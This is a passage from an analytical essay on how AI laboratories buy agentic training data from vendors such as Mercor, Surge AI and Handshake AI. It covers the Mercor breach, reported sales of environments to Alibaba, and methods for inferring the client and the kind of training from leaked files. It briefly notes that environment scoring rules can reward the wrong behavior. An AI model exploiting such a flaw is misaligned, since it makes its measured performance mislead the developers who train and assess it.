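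Most of this account of the work comes from the unnamed source. Bloomberg cites the documents for the codename and the workers' former employers, which included Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and KKR, but cites the source for the pay, the weekly quota and the eventual use of the spreadsheets. If the source was wrong about that use, OpenAI might have been using the spreadsheets only to test its models. OpenAI's reply is consistent with either use. A spokesperson said that the company works with experts "to improve and evaluate the capability of our models", and that third-party suppliers recruit, manage and pay them. Neither OpenAI nor Bloomberg named the supplier, and OpenAI didn't mention Mercury in its reply.

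The project was probably small compared with everything OpenAI buys. If 100 people each submitted one model a week for a year, at ten hours per model, OpenAI would get 5,200 models for about $7.8 million in pay, plus the vendor's share. That is a tiny part of the estimated $10 billion or more that laboratories spent on such data in 2025.

The bankers' work doesn't fit conversational training well. The formulas in a financial model for a merger depend on each other, so a mistake in the first year's revenue carries through to the final price. A junior analyst builds the model in stages, checks whether the totals agree and corrects any errors. A laboratory could try to train an AI to write the whole file in one response, but it seems more likely that OpenAI wanted one that could work the way the analyst does. Bloomberg reported that the contractors had early access to an AI meant to take over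 entry-level tasks at investment banks. However, the project's data were prompts and finished spreadsheets, which could be used to train either kind of AI.

### Real work for OpenAI and Handshake AI

In January 2026, WIRED reported on a project that OpenAI was running with Handshake AI, and this time the instructions specified how long the tasks should be. According to *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026), the magazine had reviewed internal documents and presentations. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* quotes one document, in which OpenAI asked contractors to take "long-term or complex work (hours or days+)" from their own occupations and turn each piece into a task.

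OpenAI wanted the files themselves, such as documents, spreadsheets, presentations, images or whole code repositories, rather than a description of the work. It also wanted the request that had led to them. For example, a contractor who once planned an office move would supply her manager's email asking for a plan, with the floor drawings and budget attached, and the plan she delivered. OpenAI could then give a model the email and attachments and compare its plan with hers. This resembles Mercor's world-building, but with documents from real companies.

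OpenAI asked contractors to hand over work they had done for other companies, although its vendors forbid them to disclose OpenAI's projects. That work may belong to someone else, and a former employer's plans could become a test question without anyone asking the employer. OpenAI told contractors to remove or anonymize personal information, confidential data and material such as internal strategies or unreleased products, and recommended a ChatGPT-based tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for the job. Legal experts told WIRED that this relies heavily on each contractor's judgment of what is confidential, and that scrubbing can miss information embedded in code or structured data. WIRED added that it was unclear what warranties or audits OpenAI and Handshake AI had in place.

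According to Outlook Business' headline, OpenAI is collecting the files to "train" AI "agents", but in the instruction the article quotes, OpenAI wrote only that it wanted to "measure how well AI models perform on those tasks". Measurement isn't training, though whether an evaluation file can still be evidence of training is a separate question. The word "agents" is easier to defend, because testing a chatbot's conversation wouldn't require several days of someone's work. To plan the office move, a model would have to open the drawings, count the desks, notice that the budget doesn't cover the new ones and revise the plan. Agentic training is meant for tasks like this, and a laboratory that collects them from many occupations is at least preparing to find out how well its models can do them.

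There is some evidence that OpenAI went on to train on similar material. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) describes a project called Stagecraft, in which OpenAI and Handshake AI paid 3,000 to 4,000 freelance specialists to simulate work in hundreds of occupations, including soil science, animal husbandry and commercial flying. Each specialist invented a persona, defined its goals and deliverables, and wrote prompts for the tasks. Handshake AI reviewed each submission twice, and OpenAI reviewed it once more before using it for training. This short, secondhand item on an e-commerce site is much weaker evidence than a quotation from OpenAI's own instructions. If the item is accurate, OpenAI was training on simulated professional work by the spring of 2026, and Stagecraft had about 30 times as many people as Bloomberg had counted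 on Project Mercury.

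## The Mercor breach and the reported sales to Alibaba

Reporters learned about a few projects at a time from open links and documents passed to them. Someone who breaks into a vendor's systems could take every client's files at once, including files for projects that no open link exposes and no contractor objects to. The theft that a hacking group claimed at Mercor in March 2026 may have been such a breach, but the public has learned very little from it about how laboratories train their models. In November 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk gave better evidence that a laboratory had bought agentic training data. It reported that Mercor had sold reinforcement-learning environments to Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models.

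### How the thieves reached Mercor

The theft began with LiteLLM, a free code library that programmers use in their software to send requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Few companies inspect each new version of such a library before installing it, so an attacker who can tamper with one version can run code inside many companies. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack.

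According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP attacked a widely used security scanner and through it obtained the login details of a maintainer of the software library LiteLLM. On March 27 the group used those details to publish two tampered versions of the library, which were available for about 40 minutes. The added code searched any computer it ran on for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. Programmers download LiteLLM 97 million times a month, or about 90,000 times in an average 40 minutes, though some of the downloads in that window would have been of older, safe versions.

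It is less clear how anyone got from the stolen keys to Mercor's data. On March 30 another group claimed the theft: Lapsus$, an older extortion gang that usually tricks employees into giving up their logins. In the Fortune article *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz believe TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$. TeamPCP may have given Lapsus$ the keys to Mercor, or Lapsus$ may have got in some other way.

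### What Mercor confirmed and what others claim

Mercor confirmed the breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Nolan that the company had moved quickly to contain the incident and that outside specialists were investigating. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about what Lapsus$ said it had.

The figures for the size of the theft come from the thieves and from court filings. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes. Drawing on both sources, The Next Web lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The article also states that Mercor itself found that the breach had exposed about four terabytes, but Mercor's statements to Fortune contain no such figure, so it is safer to treat the number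 as unconfirmed. Thieves selling data have an obvious reason to exaggerate, and the contractors who sued Mercor probably had no independent way to measure what was taken.

Lapsus$ published samples that included what appeared to be Slack messages, records from an internal ticketing system, and two videos that purportedly showed Mercor's AI talking to contractors. This material fits how Mercor recruits people and runs projects. The samples make it likely that the thieves had some real data, but they are too few to confirm that the thieves took four terabytes.

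The three categories already add up to a little over four terabytes, and none of them is project files. The thieves could still have taken project files, because text takes up very little space. Business Insider read thousands of pages of Scale AI's documents in 2025. If there were 5,000 pages of 3,000 characters each, the plain text would come to about 15 megabytes, too little to change any of these figures after rounding. The guides for every project Mercor has ever run could probably fit into one gigabyte.

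If the Slack messages are genuine, they are the most likely place to find information about clients. A guide records what a vendor planned to tell its contractors, but a project's Slack channel also contains the contractors' questions, the managers' corrections and announcements of changes to the client's instructions. However, it isn't clear from the samples described in the press which channels the thieves copied, and the samples could have come from one about something else, such as late payments.

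Kannegieter, who studied the breach a week after the claim, wrote that it was unclear how much labeled data or information about clients' methods had leaked, as opposed to data about the contractors. The thieves reportedly asked $1 million for a copy, without promising the buyer exclusive access. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so he calculates that the data would have been a bargain if it covered a substantial share of Mercor's projects. The low price could also suggest that the data was less valuable, since a seller with the current training plans of several leading laboratories might be expected to ask for more. But few buyers are usually willing to admit they want stolen data, and the thieves could sell the same copy repeatedly, so the price is weak evidence of what the data contained.

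### What the clients did, and Project Chordus

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. WIRED reported that Meta feared the breach had exposed how it trains its models, but Meta made no public statement. OpenAI said it was investigating but didn't pause its current projects. Anthropic hadn't commented publicly when The Next Web published its article on April 4, although the article's summary lists Anthropic among the companies investigating.

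Meta's pause does not show that it knew its files had been taken, because a client still waiting for investigators to establish what was taken would also stop sending more. OpenAI may have stayed because it had lost less, or because it depended on Mercor more. The reactions do suggest that vendors hold information their clients consider worth protecting, as the clients' use of codenames had already implied.

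WIRED also identified one of the Meta projects, codenamed Chordus, and described it as teaching models to check their answers against several internet sources. For example, a user might ask whether a museum opens on a public holiday. The museum's page hasn't changed since last year, a tourist site lists it as open, and a recent local newspaper report has it closed for repairs. A model trained this way should notice the disagreement, give more weight to the newspaper report and tell the user what it found.

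WIRED's description of Chordus fits either conversational or agentic training. If contractors got the three pages along with the question and rated the model's final answer, the training was conversational, much like Surge AI's work on citations for Anthropic. If the model had to run the searches itself, decide which page to open and search again when two pages disagreed, it was agentic training on a small scale. The description also doesn't establish that the thieves took any files about Chordus, because a reporter can learn a project's name and purpose from a contractor.

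The public has learned less about training from the Mercor theft, which may have been enormous, than from a single Surge spreadsheet of websites. This is partly because the stolen data mostly concerns people. The breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, so a news outlet that went through the files would be handling private records, and if it paid for a copy, it would also be funding extortion. A rival laboratory that bought a copy would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Theft can therefore spread a client's secrets among its competitors without the public learning anything, whereas the openly linked files and leaked documents became known because reporters had them.

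Forbes Hrvatska's *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* relays a Forbes report in which five former Mercor employees said there had been suspicions since November 2024 that North Korean operatives were working for the company under stolen identities. Some reportedly worked on projects for American laboratories such as Anthropic. Former staff described them as among the best at programming tasks and said one worked 80-hour weeks. One of the first suspects was a trusted project lead, whom Mercor dismissed after its fraud-detection systems supported the suspicion. Mercor now uses an outside firm to check identities and claims to have some of the best detection in the industry. If the former employees are right, people the client had never vetted could read its project files for months with ordinary access, and no one would have announced a breach.

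### The reported trade with Chinese laboratories

A vendor's sales records can also reveal a client's order. By the end of August 2026, Forbes had published an investigation by Anna Tong into American vendors with Chinese clients. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a summary in the Bosnian edition, Forbes BiH, says that documents Forbes obtained show Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing working with large Chinese companies, including Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance. The United States strictly limits exports of advanced chips to China but has so far not seriously restricted sales of training data.

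Forbes reported an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got the estimate from two entrepreneurs, who said they had received it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives would have had to guess what the other four laboratories were spending. The estimate also covers every kind of data labeling, and Forbes gave no separate figure for environments, so it can't show how much agentic training the Chinese laboratories are buying.

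The figures for individual vendors add up to less than a fifth of the total. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) relays Forbes's findings that Chinese laboratories bring AfterQuery at least $50 million in recurring revenue, and that Chinese customers made up roughly 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when its annualized revenue reached $2 billion. Two percent of that would be $40 million a year. The remaining $410 million would have to come from Surge, Turing and others, which is possible but would make some of them far more dependent on China than Mercor is.

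Several other sources have since repeated the $500 million figure without adding evidence. Townhall, a conservative outlet, was covering a report by an advocacy group that wants restrictions on these sales, and the group had taken the number from Forbes. ChinaTalk's article opens with "roughly half a billion dollars", presumably the same estimate.

On November 11, in ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, the newsletter reported that it had found at least nine American vendors that help Chinese laboratories. They were Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. As EconoTimes points out, both the work and the evidence varied from company to company, so the list doesn't establish that all nine sold environments. Some may only have supplied written answers or ratings. Even for the vendors with the most reporting behind them, the claims differ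 a good deal in strength:

| Reported relationship | Basis for the claim | What the vendor sold |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor and Alibaba | Data that ChinaTalk reviewed | Software-engineering environments |
| Mercor and an Alibaba employee | Messages that Forbes described | Not identified |
| Mercor and an unnamed Chinese laboratory | An anonymous source from a Chinese laboratory | Not identified |
| Surge AI and the laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai | The belief of SemiAnalysis, a research firm | Environments |
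| AfterQuery and Chinese laboratories | Revenue that Forbes reported | Not identified |

Some of this evidence is indirect. SemiAnalysis, for example, believes that Surge's environments played a major part in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. But a model can get better at office software for other reasons. Its developer may have had a stronger model produce thousands of good spreadsheets and then trained its own model to imitate them, a cheaper technique known as distillation. An improvement in the finished model is therefore poor evidence of what the laboratory bought.

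### Where the Alibaba evidence came from

Only the first row of the table names a client and a product and rests on something like a record. ChinaTalk writes that Mercor sold the environments to Alibaba "as shown in data we were able to access". That sentence gives no date, price or number of environments, and the newsletter's entry on Mercor doesn't identify who provided the data or whether it was, for example, an invoice, a file list or a screenshot. Neither this entry nor EconoTimes' account connects the data to the March theft. Someone at Mercor or Alibaba could equally have passed it on, or Mercor could have left it behind an open link. ChinaTalk may also have found the data somewhere that Mercor had meant to be public, in which case the Alibaba case isn't a vendor leak.

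Forbes's earlier reporting makes the claim more credible. Forbes described communications that suggested purchase arrangements between Mercor and an Alibaba employee but didn't identify what was bought, which ChinaTalk later did. However, the two outlets may have seen material from the same source, in which case ChinaTalk's report would add detail but very little confirmation.

The companies' replies don't settle the matter. When Forbes asked, some vendors declined to comment and others said they don't disclose their clients. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) reports that none of the four vendors in the Forbes investigation responded to the New York Post in August. By then they had more reason for caution because Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, was arguing that companies with US government contracts shouldn't help Chinese firms on the Pentagon's list of military-linked companies.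 Mercor had reportedly won a government contract in July.

Mercor said more after the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, publicly criticized it for selling training data to Chinese clients. On December 4, RB.RU's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026) relayed Forbes's report that Mercor's chief executive had confirmed working with Chinese clients, said they brought in less than 1% of revenue, and rejected the accusation that Mercor was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. His figure doesn't necessarily contradict Forbes's 2%, because Mercor's total revenue had grown a great deal since the second quarter. As relayed, his confirmation concerned Chinese clients in general, so it makes the sale to Alibaba more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

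Mercor also seems to want more of this business. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who know of a plan to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients.

### Why this is the closest case to a record of agentic training

A software-engineering environment usually starts from a real program. According to ChinaTalk, vendors spend heavily on companies' private code, including its old bugs and the engineers' fixes. The laboratory gives its model the code as it was before a fix and checks whether the model can find one. For example, an online shop's checkout might charge tax twice on discounted items. The model reads the complaint, searches the code for the tax calculation, changes a line and runs the program. If the total is still wrong, it has to look elsewhere. The environment then scores the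 attempt, and the laboratory adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

The data reportedly sold to Alibaba was for agentic training. The reports identify the vendor, the client and a kind of data that a laboratory would normally buy to train an agent. Each earlier leak lacked at least one of these. Google's manuals for Bard described conversational work, and OpenAI could have used the professional work it ordered for something other than training an agent.

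Alibaba also had a good reason to buy. Environments often contain mistakes, such as a scoring rule that rewards the wrong behavior, and a laboratory finds them by having its model make thousands of attempts. ChinaTalk cites a study suggesting that such attempts take up more than 70% of the time in this stage of training. They also need chips with a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips lack. An environment that an American laboratory has already tested would save Alibaba some of that work, and Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought exactly the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic for this reason.

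The reported sale doesn't establish that Alibaba was training an agent. Nobody outside ChinaTalk can check whether its data describes a completed sale, a sample or an offer. Even if Alibaba did buy environments, it may have used them only to measure how well its model repairs code. I'd be surprised if it had paid for a whole set of environments just for testing, but it could easily have made a small purchase for that purpose.

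Mercor's training guide from September 2026 describes improving one of Alibaba's Qwen models, but it doesn't identify any purchase by Alibaba.

The kind of agent is also uncertain. ChinaTalk argues that vendors who sell coding environments are also helping Chinese models learn to find and exploit software weaknesses. But according to EconoTimes, the newsletter also cautioned that coding work alone doesn't necessarily teach a model to do this, and its investigation didn't establish that any of the reported sales covered cybersecurity or biology. An agent that repairs an online shop's checkout, for example, may be useful for little besides programming.

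Alibaba may not have had the environments made to order. Forbes describes "off-the-shelf" datasets, which a vendor makes once and sells to several buyers. Each additional copy costs the vendor almost nothing, and the product loses value as models improve, so the vendor has reason to sell it widely and soon. ChinaTalk reports that American laboratories may pay four or five times as much to keep a product exclusive. If Mercor's environments were off the shelf, a record of the sale would show what Alibaba was willing to buy, but the tasks would reflect what Mercor thought laboratories wanted, or what an earlier client wanted.

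## Telling the client and the kind of training from an exposed file

A reader who uses an exposed project file as evidence has to infer which client it belongs to (attribution) and what kind of training it describes (classification). Suppose a file describes a model that processes claims in a copy of an insurer's software. A reader could attribute the work to the wrong laboratory, or classify the model as a chatbot when it is an agent. News coverage has focused mostly on attribution, because a famous client makes the story more newsworthy.

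### Clues to the client

A leftover logo, like Google's in some of Scale AI's files, is a good clue to the client's identity if the vendor was trying to hide it, because nobody has an obvious reason to add one. But strangers could edit some of Scale's files, and somebody could plant a file with a false name, so a logo is much more convincing if the version history shows that the vendor's staff added it.

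Product names are easier to misread. A file may name a product because the client makes it, because the client wants to beat it, or because the client's model has to use it. Google's contractors found references to Claude in the platform where they rated Gemini, and someone with only a screenshot of that platform might have mistaken Anthropic for the client. ChinaTalk describes a vendor that builds a copy of PowerPoint for a model to practice in. The files for such a project would mention PowerPoint throughout, even if Microsoft had no part in it.

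Private code causes the same confusion. According to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Mercor was looking for a startup's co-founder or technical chief who could authorize access to a large codebase in commercial use. An environment made from that code could contain the startup's name throughout, but the startup would be Mercor's supplier, not its client.

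Some invented numbers illustrate how well a product name identifies the client. Suppose a vendor works for six laboratories and has equally many files from each. A client's product name remains in 60% of its own files and appears, as a rival or a tool, in 10% of the files of each of the other five. The probability that a file containing the name belongs to that client is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 5 × 0.1), or about 55%. That is far better than one in six, but a reader who assumed the file was that client's would still be wrong nearly half the time. What the contractors do with the product can be stronger evidence. If they correct its mistakes in 50% of the client's own files and in 1% of each other laboratory's, the probability that a file containing such corrections belongs to the client is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.01), or about 91%.

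A vendor's known contracts only narrow the list of possible clients. Surge AI's work for Anthropic, for example, doesn't prove that Surge's safety guidance was written for Claude. Mercor claims to have worked for every frontier laboratory, so its name on a file rules out almost none of them. Contracts are a stronger clue when a vendor has fewer kinds of customer. ChinaTalk reports that AfterQuery gets half of its $100 million in annual recurring revenue from Chinese business, so a Chinese client would be a reasonable first guess for one of its files. But revenue is a poor guide to the number of files, because one large order can bring in as much as 20 small ones.

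A confidentiality mark shows only that someone wanted to keep the file secret, and that may have been the vendor. Vendors keep their own methods and suppliers secret, as well as their clients. For example, Mercor told TechCrunch that a few startups had accepted its offer for their code, but wouldn't discuss the contracts.

A reader who identifies the client correctly can still mistake the vendor's decisions for the client's, as with the website list that Anthropic said it hadn't known about. A file shows what the client decided only if it contains something the vendor would be unlikely to come up with alone, such as a description of where an unreleased model fails.

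A vendor may also have written a generic template and used it for several clients, or for none. Surge, for example, told Inc. that its safety guidance was for internal research. A reader could test such a claim by looking for the same paragraphs in the vendor's files for other projects. If they appear under two codenames, the vendor probably wrote them.

Datasets that a vendor sells to several buyers are harder to interpret, because they can mislead without containing any errors. Mercor's sales page *Off-the-shelf data* offers to add data for a customer's own field, so one order can mix tasks that anyone can buy with tasks exclusive to that customer. The page also promises same-day sample tasks from any dataset, so a company could have some of Mercor's tasks without having bought anything.

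An exclusive contract can stop a vendor from reselling its copy of PowerPoint, but ChinaTalk points out that the vendor can still build a similar one for a competitor and avoid the mistakes it made the first time. Surge advertises environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". If two files closely resemble each other, the most likely explanation is that the same vendor wrote them.

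### Four questions about the work

Classification depends on what the model will have to do. Four questions cover most of it:

1. Does the model have to take many steps, each of which depends on the result of the last?
2. Does the model act in software, for example by clicking, calling other programs or running code?
3. Can a machine check the outcome?
4. Would the task take a skilled person hours or days?

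If the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both yes, that is enough to classify a file as agentic. Questions 3 and 4 provide supporting evidence. A laboratory that trains a model by trial and error needs automatic scoring, since nobody could read tens of thousands of attempts. The score may come from a test program or from another model that applies a rubric. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes a software-engineering test, APEX-SWE, that uses both. Questions 3 and 4 are not enough on their own because a machine can also check the answer to an arithmetic problem, which involves no agent, and a chatbot may answer in ten seconds a question that would take a person all day.

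All four questions are about the model, but it is easy to answer them about the contractor by mistake. A doctor might spend ten hours writing a rubric for one piece of medical advice, while the model only has to write one answer. Instructions for world-building may never mention the model, so it is important to distinguish "no" from "the file doesn't show it".

### The episodes compared

The table below applies the questions to the episodes reported between December 2024 and November 2026. The evidence is strong if the client or vendor has acknowledged the work or the public can read the file. It is medium if a news outlet described files or data that readers can't check. It is weak if the claim comes from a single unnamed person, a research firm's belief or a short secondhand item.

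| Episode | Client | Kind of work | Training or evaluation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard manuals at Scale AI | Google | Conversational | Training | Medium |
| Project Bulba at Scale AI | Google | Conversational | Unclear, because contractors may have compared or rewritten answers | Medium |
| Project Xylophone at Scale AI | xAI | Conversational | Training | Medium |
| At least nine other projects at Scale AI | xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Medium, but only that they existed |
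| Speech clips at Scale AI | Meta | Conversational | Training | Medium |
| Safety guidance at Surge AI | Unknown, perhaps none | Conversational | Training or Surge's own research | Strong for the file, none for a client |
| Website list at Surge AI | Anthropic, which says it never saw the list | Conversational | Training | Strong |
| Comparison of Gemini with Claude | Google | Conversational | Evaluation, according to Google | Strong |
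| Project Omni at Alignerr | Meta | Conversational | Training | Medium |
| Project Lily | OpenAI | Conversational | Training | Strong |
| Project Mercury | OpenAI | Borderline | Probably training | Medium for the client, weak for the use |
| Real work collected with Handshake AI | OpenAI | Probably agentic | Evaluation, in the instruction quoted | Medium |
| Project Stagecraft at Handshake AI | OpenAI | Possibly agentic | Training | Weak |
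| Project Chordus at Mercor | Meta | Borderline | Training | Medium for the client, weak for the kind of work |
| Samples from the Mercor theft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| Environments reportedly sold by Mercor | Alibaba | Agentic | Probably training | Medium |
| Environments reportedly sold by Surge AI | Moonshot and Z.ai | Agentic | Probably training | Weak |

Every row with strong evidence describes conversational work. For the agentic work, no client has confirmed the details and readers can't open the file. The work collected with Handshake AI is only probably agentic because the published quotations don't mention tools. Stagecraft is a weaker case, since a model could answer some of the specialists' prompts in a single response.

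Project Chordus is borderline because the description of its goal, checking answers against several internet sources, doesn't show whether Meta's model did the searching. That leaves questions 1 and 2 open. Questions 3 and 4 don't help, because checking a fact is quick and no report describes how the project scored its results. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* reports that in the channel for a Meta project of this kind, staff learned only that Mercor was reassessing the scope, so the contractors may not have known much more than the public. A line or two of the instruction guide could settle whether the training was agentic, for example by telling contractors to mark the model down for opening only one source.

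Project Mercury looks agentic because the bankers worked in stages, but it isn't clear that OpenAI's model had to do the same. The files might show that it did if they included requests for each intermediate version of the spreadsheet, or for a copy of Excel in which a model could practice. Bloomberg reported neither request, and human reviewers did the checking.

Secondhand reports can make a borderline case look settled. According to El Chmouri, a person familiar with Mercury said that contractors fix any problems before their work is "plugged into OpenAI's systems". In The Decoder's summary, the reviewers' feedback goes directly into OpenAI's training data. The summary replaces the contractors' work with reviewers' feedback, and "systems" with training data. Someone who read only the summary would see no reason to doubt that "training" belongs in the table.

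### Does testing an agent count as evidence of training one?

OpenAI's instructions to Handshake AI's contractors were about measuring how well models do real work. People disagree about whether a file like that can be evidence of agentic training, and each side has a good argument.

One argument for counting only training files is that a test is useful only if it stays out of training. A model that has practiced on the test questions may remember the answers, and its score would then be a poor measure of how it handles new tasks. In January, Mercor (2026) reported that its partner Applied Compute had trained a model on 874 tasks set in 50 simulated workplaces, none of which appeared in Mercor's benchmark, APEX-Agents. If a benchmark file leaked, we could safely conclude only that a careful laboratory had not trained on those particular tasks.

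People also test agents for reasons other than building them. Vendors publish benchmarks to attract customers, and Mercor created APEX-SWE with another company, Cognition. A laboratory that had promised not to train agents might buy such tests to confirm that its models couldn't do the tasks.

One Mercor project would pass most of the four-question test even though it is an evaluation. In a listing reposted by aitrainer.work, Mercor recruits skilled people to attempt open-ended machine-learning research on an isolated Linux computer, with fixed limits on time and computing power. The client or vendor then judges AI agents against their results, which doesn't require training a model on the data.

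The opposing argument is that files for testing an agent and files for training one are nearly interchangeable. Both a test and a reinforcement-learning environment consist of a task, a place to attempt it and a way to score the attempt. To turn the test into training, a laboratory only has to use the scores to adjust the model. Suppliers don't always separate the two purposes either. TechCrunch reports that Mercor wanted startups' code for AI evaluations or potentially for training. The people in the research listing have to hand over a recording of their whole session, which a laboratory could use to train a model to copy human actions. But they may use AI assistants such as Claude Code while they work, which makes the recordings less useful as examples of human behavior.

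Collecting days of work from professionals in many occupations is expensive, and a laboratory that pays for the test will usually want to fix the failures it finds in its agents.

It isn't easy to tell from the file alone whether its tasks are for testing a model or training one. The number of tasks is an unreliable clue. A test needs only enough tasks to give a stable score, and APEX-SWE has 200 while APEX-Agents has 480. Laboratories reportedly order rubrics for training by the tens of thousands, but Mercor reports that training on fewer than 1,000 tasks nearly doubled one model's score, so a file with 700 tasks could be for either purpose. Labels can mislead too. Mercor called its 874 training tasks a "dev set", a term engineers normally use for examples kept aside to check a model during development. Instructions and orders are better clues. A warning never to reuse the tasks suggests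 a test, and weekly orders for more of whatever the model got wrong suggest training.

An evaluation file is good evidence that a client is interested in agents, but weaker evidence that it is training them. The training data would be in other files, and the evaluation file can't show when any training began or how much there was.

### A training guide that Mercor published

A vendor's full description of agentic training is a useful comparison for the leaked files. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents*, published on September 1, 2026, explains how the company trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 397 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Mercor worked with the developers of SkyRL, a public software package for reinforcement learning that began at the University of California, Berkeley.

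The training data were 1,928 expert-written tasks in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Each task takes place in a simulated company with dozens of documents, spreadsheets and slide decks, as well as chat and email servers. For each attempt, the system starts a separate copy of the company on an isolated computer. The model reads the request, then opens files, calls programs or runs code until it has an answer. A checking program then scores the result, using another model as judge.

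Mercor's settings gave the model 16 attempts at each of the 1,928 tasks, or about 31,000 attempts per pass through the data. A model can learn from a task that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, because the software can compare the good attempts with the bad ones. If the model always fails a task, the software has no successful attempt to copy. Mercor therefore began with a trial run on 32 tasks that had produced a mixture of scores.

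Mercor then tested the model on the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, which have the same format as the training tasks but share no companies or prompts with them. The model's pass rate on a single attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%.

The answer to the first three of the four questions is clearly yes. The model takes many steps in software, and a machine scores the outcome. In a comparison of training methods, a smaller Qwen model took about 21 turns per task under one method and 32 under another. Mercor doesn't say how long a person would need, though some attempts ran to 128,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), enough to fill a long book. This was certainly training, because the guide separates the training tasks from the test.

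The guide contains several things that the published accounts of leaked files lack:

- the exact model and its size, whereas the Project Lily files didn't identify the model that OpenAI was training
- the number of training tasks and their subjects
- the score before and after training, on tasks the model hadn't practiced
- the training method, including the settings that didn't help
- the training script, the finished model and records of its test attempts, which other people can download and check

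A vendor's ordinary project files probably wouldn't contain the scores, because the laboratory normally does the training and doesn't tell the vendor how it went. Mercor knew the result because it ran the training itself. It also reports that its tool for editing PowerPoint files gave the model an empty reply even when an edit had worked. Fixing this and similar faults raised the smaller model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69% before any training. Someone who saw only the two scores in a leak could mistake the effect of the repairs for an improvement in the model.

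Mercor sells the data, so it had a commercial reason to publish its conclusion that the data mattered more than the choice of training method. The best single change of method added 3.9 points, against 10 to 12 points for the training as a whole. That comparison favors Mercor's product, but this doesn't make the numbers wrong. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the public test on the finished model. Repeating the training would be harder, because the 1,928 tasks aren't among the materials Mercor lists as released.

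The guide shows that data for training agents exists and works, but it doesn't identify a buyer. Mercor describes the tasks as off-the-shelf, so other companies may have bought the same set, but it doesn't name them or give a price. It also doesn't report whether any large laboratory has trained a model on the tasks.

Qwen is the only famous name in the guide's account of the main training run, but Mercor could use the model without Alibaba's involvement because it is free to download. Earlier in 2026, Mercor's data had gone into a version of GLM-4.7, from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, in the same way. If a draft had leaked without Mercor's explanation, a reader who saw a Qwen model, almost 2,000 agentic tasks and a sharp improvement might well have wrongly concluded that Alibaba had ordered the work. ChinaTalk's report two months later that Mercor had sold environments to Alibaba would have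 seemed to confirm this, but those environments were for software engineering, while the tasks in the guide were for consultants, bankers and lawyers.

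## How often leaks surface, how late, and what silence means

Most project files never reach the public. If two years pass without a leak showing that a particular laboratory trains agents, the laboratory may not be training them, or it may be training them without any files leaking. How strongly the lack of a leak supports one explanation over the other depends on how often such files leak, which a simple model can help estimate.

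### The chance of a useful leak

Outsiders can learn from a leak that a project trains agents only if three things happen. A file from the project has to become accessible to someone outside, through an open link, a contractor or a theft. Let *a* be the average number of times this happens in a year. Someone then has to find the file and publish or describe it, which happens with probability *q*. The published part also has to be clear enough for readers to recognize agentic training, for example because it describes a model clicking through a copy of an office program. Let *r* be the probability of that. The average number of useful leaks a year is then

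h = a × q × r

and the chance of at least one useful leak in *t* years is

1 − exp(−ht)

where exp(−ht) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −ht. To see where this comes from, cut the period into days. If h is 0.03, the chance of getting through one day without a useful leak is 1 − 0.03/365. Multiplying that number by itself 730 times, once for each day in two years, gives about 0.942, the same as exp(−0.06).

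Nobody has measured *a*, *q* or *r*, so the values here are invented. Suppose a file from the project becomes accessible once every two years on average (*a* = 0.5), someone finds and publishes it 30% of the time (*q* = 0.3), and a published file is clear enough to be useful 20% of the time (*r* = 0.2). Then *h* is 0.03 per year, and the chance of a useful leak in two years is about 6%. None of the three values is extreme, but their product is small because a file must become accessible, be published and be clear enough.

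The rate also depends on the client, because reporters have more reason to pursue a file about Google than one about a little-known startup. If *q* for the startup is 0.03, the chance over two years drops to 0.6%. A large program is more likely to leak than a single project. If a laboratory runs 20 agentic projects with *h* = 0.03 each, and their leaks are independent, the chance that at least one produces a useful leak in two years is 70%.

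### What two silent years should change

If someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has an agentic project, then about 200 of every 1,000 such laboratories would have one. If h, the yearly chance that a project produces a useful leak, is 0.03, about 188 of those 200 will go two years without one. So will all 800 laboratories that have no project, leaving aside false alarms. The share of silent laboratories that have a project is therefore 188/988, or 19%, so two years of silence lower the estimate by about one percentage point.

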